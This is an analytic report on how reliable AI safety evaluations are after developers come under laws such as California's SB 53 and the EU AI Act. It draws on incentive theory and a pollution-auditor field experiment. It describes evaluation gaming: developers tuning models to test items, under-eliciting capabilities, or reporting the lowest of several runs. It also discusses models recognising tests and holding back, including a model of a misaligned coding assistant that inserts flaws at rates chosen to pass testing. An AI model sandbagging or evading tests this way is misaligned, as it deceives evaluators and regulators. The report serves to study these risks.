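# Reliability of AI safety evaluations run after developers sign regulatory or licensing commitments

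## What AI developers have committed to, and which test results come after

AI safety evaluations test what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards hold. The companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier developers, run these tests before a release and publish at least some of the results. For years, a bad result delayed a developer and hurt its reputation. Since 1 January 2026, when California's SB 53 law came into force, some results have also had legal consequences, and the European Union, New York and Illinois have laws that do the same or soon will. It is still unclear whether results reported under these laws deserve as much trust as results reported voluntarily.

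A developer might test whether its new model could give expert-level help to someone building a biological weapon, and report that the model falls just short of its capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised extra safeguards. In 2024, the company would have published that result by choice. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to comply with their own published safety rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The developer is therefore legally required to apply the safeguards its rules attach to the threshold if the model scores above it, but not if the model scores below. The developer still sets the threshold, runs the test and reports the score, and it now has a legal reason, as well as commercial ones, to prefer a score below the threshold.

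No published study appears to compare a developer's safety test results from before and after it came under a regulatory or licensing commitment. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from theory, experiments, and the record of other regulated industries. Applying it to AI requires care about what the tests measure, whom each commitment binds and from what date, and how a commitment could change a result.

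### The tests and who runs them

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it. They give it tasks in areas such as virology or breaking into computer systems, and score the answers. A low score is reassuring only if the testers were skilled and tried hard, because otherwise the score understates the model's real ability. Evaluators call this under-elicitation.

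A behaviour evaluation tests what the model tends to do, such as whether it deceives the people it works for or evades the software that monitors it. The concern here is that the model may recognise the test and act differently as a result (evaluation awareness). In a safeguard evaluation, people or programs try to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring on the version of the model that customers will receive. The same model can do well on one kind of evaluation and badly on another. For example, it might have extensive knowledge of pathogens and never volunteer it, but reveal it when someone phrases the question as fiction.

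SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model's contribution must come from giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Assessing the weapons risk requires capability and safeguard tests, and assessing the risk of evasion requires behaviour tests, though the statute does not sort evaluations into these categories.

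Under the statute, a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report to the state. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without that exemption, a company that looked hard for deception would create reportable incidents, and so would have a reason to look less.

Developers do much of this testing themselves. The newspaper Business Standard raises the concern that the company that creates the technology is also its main assessor. Private evaluators and government institutes test some models too, generally with access that the developer grants. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties, and to disclose for each new model how much outside evaluators were involved. The law seems to allow a developer to report that none were.

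A safety framework (called a "frontier AI framework" in SB 53) sets out which risks a developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. A system card, or model card, describes a particular model's tests and safeguards. Both kinds of document existed before the law. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but complained that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Under the statute, developers can publish the required information in a system card. Results from before and after a developer came under a given commitment therefore appear in the same kind of document, often in much the same format. This makes the results easier to compare, but it also makes it easy to miss that the document's legal status has changed.

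### How far each commitment binds

A commitment is binding if breaking it can bring a legal penalty or the loss of permission to operate. Otherwise it is voluntary, even if the developer formally signed it. A few arrangements fall between statutes and voluntary pledges because they get some legal force from another source.

Statutes bind developers most firmly, and they apply whether or not a developer agrees to them. SB 53 applies according to size. A company that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, it is a large frontier developer, and most of the evaluation duties apply to that group. A fast-growing company can therefore become subject to these duties on January 1 without any new law taking effect, and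 its test results from then on count as "after" results.

A large frontier developer must publish its framework, follow it, and review it every year. With each new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A public complaint against OpenAI already relies on the duty of a developer to follow its own framework.

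SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exemption, which was added late, among the amendments that softened the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. If SB 53 changes how companies test, the fine is probably a small part of the reason, because a delayed release, litigation and bad publicity could all cost more.

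The approach relies on developers to produce the evidence and on government to check it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this combination as a way to generate evidence about a fast-moving technology without locking in bad policy. Government checking is the weaker half, and they say California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

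New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes detailed obligations for developers and a new state office that can make rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and delayed enforcement until January 2027. The attorney general can sue over false statements as well as missed reports, according to the firm's earlier alert, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

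Illinois's law is the first in any state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars any financial interest between auditor and developer, forbids the developer to make payment depend on the findings, and gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor examines compliance, though, which covers whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require, where it deviated, and how good its internal controls are. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran every test it promised without assessing whether the tests were hard enough.

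In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in its comparison of the laws.

The EU AI Act gives its regulator broader powers. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines. The power to run evaluations matters most for reliability because it lets the Office check a developer's figure against its own. SB 53 gives California's officials no such power. None of these four laws requires a licence before a model's release, unlike China's registration regime.

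The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet its duties under the AI Act, including through a safety framework and a report on each model. Signing is voluntary and gives a provider a recognised way to show compliance. Providers that don't sign are still bound by the Act and must show compliance by other means. (A separate EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, works the same way.) Breaking a commitment in the code doesn't itself lead to a fine, but it can reveal a breach of the Act, which does.

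Testing agreements with government institutes are less binding, because no statute fines a developer for letting one lapse. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test models by arrangement with developers, sometimes before release. The American agreements began in August 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. When an institute's own staff run the tests, the developer makes fewer of the choices that affect the results than when its own team runs them.

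The last type of commitment is the voluntary pledge, such as the one sixteen companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. The newest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's preferred term for AI), which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment through internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. Business Standard adds that the Accord doesn't prescribe a common auditor or a single testing method.

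The Accord creates no regulatory requirement and carries no penalty, although Trump called it morally binding. It is therefore useful here only as a comparison with binding commitments. If system cards changed as much after the Accord as after a statute, legal penalties would be a poor explanation for the change. The comparison is rough, because any signatory large enough to be covered by SB 53 had already been subject to that law for nine months.

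### Dates, duties and penalties

For each instrument, the table gives the dates that separate earlier test results from later ones. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) gives the date SB 53 was introduced, and Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) gives its start date. For Illinois, the first date is the Senate vote listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), because the bill began in January 2025 as an amendment to another statute. The Illinois penalties and start dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which dates the governor's signature to 7 July, a day later than Levi and colleagues do.

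| Instrument | Announced | Signed | In force and enforceable | What it requires of evaluations | Penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 (proposal) | June 2024 | In force August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Evaluation and adversarial testing of models with systemic risk; documentation for the AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for misleading information supplied to the regulator |
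| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 (introduced) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Published framework with thresholds; summaries of risk assessments and results with each new model | Up to $1 million per violation; good-faith exemption |
| New York RAISE Act | June 2025 (passed) | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Published safety protocols | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
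| Illinois SB 315 | 21 May 2026 (Senate vote) | 6 or 7 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Framework and summaries much as in California, plus a yearly independent compliance audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million; good-faith exemption |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | By each company, from mid-2025 | No force of its own; the AI Act's dates apply | Safety framework and a report on each model | None of its own; the AI Act's fines apply |
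| CAISI and AISI testing agreements | August 2024 (first US agreements) | By each company | From signature; no statutory enforcement | Access for government testers | None in statute |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | May 2024 | Not enforceable | Published frameworks with risk thresholds | None |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | 29 September 2026 | Not enforceable | Internal controls and an external auditor or evaluator | None |

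Because the dates overlap, the same test result can come before one instrument and after another. A large developer's system card from October 2026 counts as "after" for SB 53 and the AI Office's enforcement powers, but "before" for New York and Illinois. The penalties also cover different statements. California bans any materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, including one in a blog post, while the European fine in the last column applies to what a provider tells the regulator.

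### The FRONTIER Act

The most prominent federal AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, would license independent verifiers, not AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain an independent verification organisation. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license these organisations. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

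The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, would require the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the fault and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to act. This would give verifiers a reason to report faults despite wanting to keep the developer as a client.

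Developers would not need permission to release a model. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend or restrict it through a provisional order lasting up to 45 days or a renewable final order lasting up to 90 days. Disobeying an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

None of this was law at the start of December 2026. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new obligations in the areas that SB 53 and its counterparts cover. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline, but no full text, that would let more protective state laws survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte,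 who had not agreed to the changes. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects pressure for frontier safety legislation but says divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain.

### Four ways a commitment can change a result

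Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer testing for help with biological weapons sets its threshold at a score of 60 percent on a test of weapons planning. Without SB 53 it would have reported 70 percent. Under SB 53 it reports 50 percent, so it never has to apply the extra safeguards. At least four different things could explain the 20-point difference.

The model may really be safer. Perhaps the developer removed dangerous material from the training data to avoid the duties that apply above the threshold, so the model lacks knowledge it would otherwise have had. The lower score would then reflect a drop in dangerous ability, which is what the law is meant to achieve.

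The developer may instead have changed what it tests, where it draws the line, or what it reports. SB 53 allows all three. A developer sets its own thresholds and can amend its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework also sets out how the developer decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer has to report only summaries, and it may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

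A developer can also lower scores by tuning the model or the test. It can train the model on material close to the test items, so that the model refuses those questions but can still give the same information when asked in different words. Or it can allow fewer attempts per question, remove access to software tools, or use a weaker prompt. If a team investigates every score above 60 as a possible error but accepts every score below 60, its results will drift downwards even if nobody intends to deceive. SB 53's exemption would probably protect a team that acted in good faith, so long as its statements were also reasonable.

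Finally, the model may recognise that it is being evaluated and hold back. This counts against the commitment only if the commitment helped cause it. For example, legal duties might lead a developer to train on many more test-like scenarios, from which the model learns what tests look like. Evaluation awareness that would have grown anyway also makes results less reliable, but it is not an effect of the law.

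Only the last three are influence, which means any change in a reported result that the commitment caused without an equal change in the property the test is meant to measure. Write ΔR for the change that the commitment causes in the reported result, and ΔP for the change it causes in the underlying property, on the same scale:

influence = ΔR − ΔP

In the example, ΔR is −20. If the model's real ability (P) also fell by 20 points, influence is zero. If P fell by only 5, influence is −15, and three quarters of the apparent improvement is an artefact. Both changes are measured against what would have happened without the commitment, not against last year's model, which differs for many other reasons. Influence is hard to measure in practice because evaluators can observe P only through tests, and a system card can report the same result for a model that has lost dangerous knowledge as for one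 that has learned to refuse the test questions.

Commitments can also make developers more cautious. A developer with an ambiguous result may declare the threshold crossed because it expects unneeded safeguards to cost less than a lawsuit over an understated risk. It may also test more rigorously than before, or write "we cannot exclude" where it once wrote "no". SB 53's low cap on fines and good-faith exemption weaken this incentive, and delaying a flagship model could cost far more than the fine, so developers under that law may well lean towards passing instead. A ban on misleading statements can also lead a company to disclose less, since SB 53 encourages disclosure beyond the mandatory summaries but doesn't require it. If some developers lean towards caution and others towards passing, the industry average could stay flat even though almost every individual result had changed.

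## What incentive theory predicts about results after a commitment

Whether a developer leans towards caution or towards passing depends on its incentives, and economic theory supports two opposing predictions. Results may become more reliable after a commitment, because regulators can punish false statements and outsiders start to interpret silence as bad news. Or they may become less reliable, because the developer's score now determines whether it must pay for safeguards or delay a release. Both predictions follow from well-established models, most of them decades older than AI evaluation. The models indicate which patterns to look for, but not how large the effects are.

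### Punishable falsehoods and suspicious silence

Penalties affect a developer with an ambiguous result most directly. Let q be the developer's own estimate of the chance that its model is over the capability threshold, L the cost of wrongly declaring it under, and C the cost of the extra safeguards. Declaring the threshold crossed is the cheaper choice when

qL > C

If the safeguards cost $5 million and the only risk is SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the developer never gains by being cautious. The EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in revenue. If the safeguards cost €30 million and the regulator was certain to catch the error and impose the full fine, the company should declare the threshold crossed whenever q, the probability that the model has crossed it, is above 5 percent.

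Penalties can also make silence informative. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) make essentially the same argument. In Milgrom's version, a salesman faces a buyer, or a regulated firm faces its regulator. The salesman has data about the product and may report it precisely, vaguely or not at all, but cannot lie.

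Suppose five developers have each run the same test of a dangerous ability and their models scored 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, where lower is safer. Outsiders know the five scores but not which model got which. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume every model scored the average, 30. The developers with 10 and 20 gain by publishing. The unpublished scores now average 40, so the developer with 30 publishes too. That raises the average to 45, so the developer with 40 publishes. Only the worst score remains unpublished, and outsiders correctly infer from that developer's silence that its model scored 50. Economists call this unravelling.

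Milgrom's proof is more general. Write θ for the product's quality, x for the salesman's data and r(x) for what he reports. He could always disclose everything, so he will choose a different report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as good an opinion:

E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x

A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so the two sides must have the same average across all possible data. If the left side is also never smaller than the right, the two sides are equal with probability one. The salesman's report therefore omits nothing that matters to the buyer.

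The argument holds only if reports are true, and Milgrom notes that truth-in-advertising laws could ensure this. SB 53's ban on misleading statements does something similar for AI developers. But the buyer must also be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom calls this an extreme form of verification, and suggests but does not pursue a model in which the buyer cannot verify how much data the salesman has.

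Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed what goes wrong when outsiders do not know whether there is anything to disclose. In the example, suppose that each developer has a 50 percent chance of never having run the test, and that outsiders put an untested model at 30. If developers with scores of 40 and 50 stay silent, the average silent model is at

(0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 45) / 0.7 ≈ 34

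The 0.2 is the chance that a developer ran the test and got one of the two worst scores. A developer with either score looks better by staying silent, while one with a score of 30 still gains by publishing, so unravelling stops partway. Developers that never ran the test are also hurt, because outsiders now rate them at 34, which is worse than the 30 they would otherwise get.

The same problem arises when outsiders know that a developer ran tests but not how many. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that this uncertainty makes reported data less informative, although strong evidence partly compensates. It also suggests that senders may collect too much data when data are cheap, because they then have more to choose from. Automated AI tests often cost little to repeat, so a long list of results in a system card is weak evidence of openness.

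Unravelling also depends on everyone agreeing what counts as good news. *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives uncertainty about the audience's preferences as a reason to stay silent. A high score on a hacking test might impress customers but alarm a regulator, so a developer unsure which audience matters more may prefer to publish nothing.

SB 53 partly meets the conditions for the disclosure argument, because outsiders can notice when a test named in a developer's safety framework has no result in the system card. They cannot tell in this way whether the developer ran tests that the framework leaves out, or how many times it ran the named ones. Summarising results also limits disclosure. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only k pieces of data, and the salesman reports the k most favourable. A careful buyer then assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst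 item reported. Readers of a system card could reasonably assume the same about omitted results, at least where they know that the developer ran more tests than it summarised.

### Effort moves to what the score measures

The pessimistic prediction is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist and Bank of England adviser who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. A test of weapons planning may measure real danger well as long as nobody has much reason to change the score. Once the score triggers legal duties, a developer can gain by changing the score without changing the danger.

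Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why rewarding measured performance can reduce real performance as well as distort the measure. In their model, an employer pays a worker according to measured performance, and the worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, paying more for the measured task draws effort away from the others. In their example, teachers paid according to test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. It can be better to pay such a worker a flat wage than to reward only the measurable part of the job.

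To apply this to AI, suppose that a safety team has 100 working days to spend on a model that scores 80 percent on a weapons-planning test and has a real success rate of 80 percent. A day of general safety work lowers both figures by 0.1 points. A day spent tuning the model to the test lowers the score by 0.3 points and leaves the real rate unchanged. With no commitment, the team spends every day on general work, and both figures end at 70. Now suppose that a commitment requires expensive safeguards for any score above 60. The team can avoid them with the least tuning by splitting its time equally, which brings the score to 60 and the real rate to 75. Compared with no commitment, the score is 10 points lower and the real rate is 5 points higher, so the model looks safer but is more dangerous, and the commitment's influence is −15.

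This result depends on the two kinds of work competing for the same days. If the law also leads the company to hire more safety staff, real safety and test performance can improve together. Holmström and Milgrom's model probably understates the problem in other ways. The employer in their model chooses what to measure, while SB 53 lets the developer choose. A developer could therefore pick a test that its AI model is likely to pass and never need to tune anything.

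Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, study when an agent would tell its evaluator that a useful metric exists. They find that agents prefer to reveal metrics that distinguish the hardest tasks from the rest and to conceal metrics that distinguish the easiest ones, and they illustrate this with data from rideshare platforms. By analogy, a developer might readily tell a regulator about a measure showing that some safeguard failures were hard to prevent, but conceal one showing that others were easy to prevent. An agent may also prefer revealing a noisy version of a metric to either revealing it in full or hiding it, and this can benefit the evaluator too. A regulator that insisted on exact figures might therefore never learn about some metrics.

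### Reporting the lowest of five runs

A developer can get a better-looking result without touching the model or the test. Suppose that a model's true success rate on a dangerous task is 20 percent, and that each run of the test has a standard error of 3 points. About two thirds of runs will then land between 17 and 23 percent, which is roughly the scatter one would expect from 180 attempts per run. The developer makes five independent runs and reports the lowest. The lowest of five draws from a standard normal distribution averages about −1.16, so the expected report is

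20 − (1.16 × 3) ≈ 16.5 percent

Every figure in the report is genuine, even when the developer reports only the lowest of several runs. If the threshold were 17 percent, a single run would fall below it about 16 percent of the time, but the lowest of five would do so about 58 percent of the time. With ten runs, the expected reported score falls to about 15.4 percent. An outsider who reran the test once would get 20 percent on average. Such a rerun distinguishes selection from tuning, because a tuned model would keep scoring low on the same questions and score higher only on new ones.

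*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that selection can make data more informative. It compares an evaluator who sees random observations with one who sees the most extreme observations from a larger batch. When the noise follows a normal distribution, the second evaluator is better off, provided that she allows for the selection. In the example, the lowest of five runs has a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, compared with 3 for a single run. A reader who knew about the five runs could add 3.5 points to the lowest score and get a better estimate than a single run would give. The average of all five would be better still, with a standard error of about 1.3 points.

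Selection does harm when the noise has a long tail in the direction of the selection. For example, if test software occasionally crashes and records a very low score, the lowest of five runs will often be one that crashed, and no fixed correction will make that score accurate.

The assumption that fits AI least well is that the reader anticipates the selection. In one version of the model, the evaluator cannot see the number of runs but infers it from the sender's incentives and costs. Readers of a system card could rarely do that. If they believed that half of developers reported a single run and half reported the lowest of five, they might add the average correction of about 1.7 points to every result. The corrected results would then average 21.7 percent for a developer that ran the test once and 18.3 percent for one that selected, although both models are at 20 percent. Developers that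 run each test once would therefore benefit from being able to prove it.

Di Tillio and colleagues also argue against making developers disclose everything. Reading and checking data takes the evaluator time, and if the sender can gather data easily and the noise is close to normal, an evaluator can do better by agreeing to look at only a few results. The sender then has to do the work of producing good ones. A regulator with few staff might find this attractive, but the argument relies on the same unlikely foresight about how many runs lie behind each result.

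### Models built for AI evaluation

In newer work on AI, the AI system itself sometimes games the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers a coding assistant that a company tests 1,000 times and then, only if the tests reveal no security flaws in its code, uses 10,000 times. There is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it would rather insert such flaws once it is in use.

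If misaligned assistants always inserted flaws in 1 percent of tasks, the odds that an assistant that passed every test was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that can tell tests from real use behaves well in every test, so the results give no information about its later behaviour. If it cannot tell them apart, its best strategy is to insert a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37 percent chance of passing. If it passes, it then inserts about ten flaws in total. Realistic tests therefore catch many misaligned systems and limit how often the others insert flaws.

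Adding more tests does not always help. A model that expects unmistakable signs of real use can behave well until they appear, however many tests it is given. Commitments that standardise testing may also make tests easier for a model to recognise, because the format is fixed and familiar.

The 37 percent figure holds only if the assistant gains nothing from being deployed and behaving well. Under the paper's formula, if good behaviour were worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as inserting a flaw, its best strategy would be never to insert one. Kovařík and colleagues call their models illustrations and warn against reading too much into them. Applying the models to commitments is a further extrapolation, because a law acts on the developer, and the models leave out the developer's incentives.

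Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, do model the developer. An evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer then trains a model to score well, and the evaluator wants good performance on everything that matters to society, including tasks it has never thought of. If the evaluator commits to a fixed, published set of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve on anything else. If the evaluator draws a task at random from a private set, the developer does best by preparing for everything it thinks might come up. The loss to society is then at most

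4B × TV(μ, π)

where B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any one task, μ is how much each task matters to society, and π is how likely the developer thinks each task is to appear. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart μ and π are. If the developer's expectations match society's priorities, the loss is zero.

Repeated testing erodes this advantage because the developer learns more in each round about what the evaluator tends to ask. Drawing more tasks per round makes scores less noisy but reveals this information faster. The evaluator can recover by finding and filling gaps in its tests. In simulations built from a standard question-and-answer benchmark, the worst outcomes came when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated them slowly. Truong and colleagues say that many benchmarks operate this way by default.

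The paper assumes that a developer always wants a high score and can get one only by changing the model. This assumption fits dangerous-capability tests poorly. A developer facing a danger threshold wants a low score, and if it runs the test itself, it can get one by trying less hard to elicit the model's capabilities. Keeping the questions private does not prevent this unless someone else also controls how the test is run. The paper's results apply better to safeguard tests, where a high score means the model resisted attack. The paper also acknowledges that private tests are harder for outsiders to audit.

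In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make an argument about regulation without a formal model. They say that a reassuring result for an existing model depends on three assumptions: evaluators have considered every important way the model could cause harm, a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones, and the testers have brought out the model's full ability. Forecasts about future models depend on seven assumptions, including that warning signs appear early enough for developers to stop. They propose that developers be required to publish and justify their assumptions, that outside experts review them, and that development halt if the justifications are inadequate.

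Under this proposal, a developer could no longer offer a low score as proof of safety without explaining why the test was trustworthy. The proposal's main weakness is that it relies on reviewers to tell sound justifications from ones that are only plausible. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think that several of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, especially for AI systems that might cause harm on their own initiative. If an inadequate justification can halt development, developers also have a strong reason to make weak justifications look convincing, where before they had reason to influence the score.

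### Binding the method or binding the result

Much of the disagreement between the two predictions may depend on what a commitment requires. A commitment can require the developer to run particular tests in a particular way and report whatever they show. It can also require a particular score, or penalize the developer for missing it. The hypothesis is that requiring a test procedure makes results more reliable, while requiring a score or penalizing a missed one makes them less reliable.

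In the five-run example, a rule that binds the method might require the developer to make five runs and report all of them. Readers would then have the knowledge that the disclosure argument requires, and an average close to 20 percent with less error than any single run. A rule that binds the result might require a score below 17 percent without fixing the number of runs. The developer would then have a reason to repeat the test until a run scores below that threshold, which is the pressure behind Goodhart's law.

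Real commitments bind both the method and the result. A framework under SB 53, for example, can name tests and attach safeguards to a score. Researchers could therefore test the hypothesis within a single law. If it is right, results that trigger safeguards should show more influence than results the developer only has to report.

There are reasons to doubt the hypothesis. When the method is fixed, the developer knows exactly what to tune for, as in the model by Truong and colleagues, and an AI system may find the test easier to recognise. Binding the method might therefore work only alongside held-out tests, whose questions the developer has not seen. A developer that writes its own method can also make it lenient. Investors and customers may punish a bad score even when the law doesn't, so developers always face some pressure over published results.

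### What each account predicts

The table lists the results to expect after a commitment under each account. None of these patterns proves influence by itself. For example, scores might fall just below a threshold because developers improved their models until they were safe enough and then stopped.

| Account | Scores gathering just below a threshold | Gains on published tests only | More tests reported | More precautionary classifications |
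|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for false statements | No; doubtful cases move above it | No | Unclear; optional claims may shrink | Yes, if penalties exceed the cost of safeguards |
| Full disclosure (Grossman, Milgrom) | No | No | Yes, including bad results | No clear prediction |
| Disclosure with hidden tests (Dye) | Possibly, if worse results stay hidden | No | Mainly favourable ones | No |
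| Multitask incentives (Holmström and Milgrom) | Yes, if crossing it is costly | Yes | Only tests that count | No |
| Sample selection (Di Tillio and colleagues) | Yes, if developers stop running tests once they pass | No; reruns of the same test come out worse | More runs, but not more reported | No |
| Strategic AI systems (Kovařík and colleagues) | Possible, if the AI knows the threshold | Gains on any test the AI recognises | No prediction | No prediction |
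| Strategic developers (Truong and colleagues) | No prediction | Yes, with fixed tests; less with random private ones | No prediction | No prediction |
| Stated assumptions (Barnett and Thiergart) | Less room for it, if review works | Less room for it, if review works | More explanation of each test | Yes, where developers cannot justify a safe reading |

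## Experiments on who pays the tester and what a score costs

Incentive theory predicts that scores will gather just below a threshold when crossing it has unwelcome consequences, but it does not estimate how many of those scores are false. An experiment can estimate this if the researchers also measure the true values. No published experiment appears to have randomised regulation across AI developers, so the evidence comes from two other sources. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed the incentives of the auditors who measured factory pollution. Experiments on AI models change what researchers tell the model about the consequences of its score, without changing the tester's incentives.

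### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court began requiring industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. As safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

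Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new auditing system and left the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter about $700.

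Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants under the old system. The table compares the two groups. In the first and last rows, the new system's figure is the old system's figure minus the estimated effect.

| Measure | Plant chooses and pays auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
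| Auditors' readings of airborne particles at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat readings put 59 percent over it. Plants cleaning up just enough to comply therefore can't explain the bunching. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

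In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so better auditors don't explain the improvement either.

Plants responded to the more accurate audits by polluting less, and about six months after the last audit their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases with a reading more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases with a reading less than one and a half times the limit. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings.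 Capping the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves it, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

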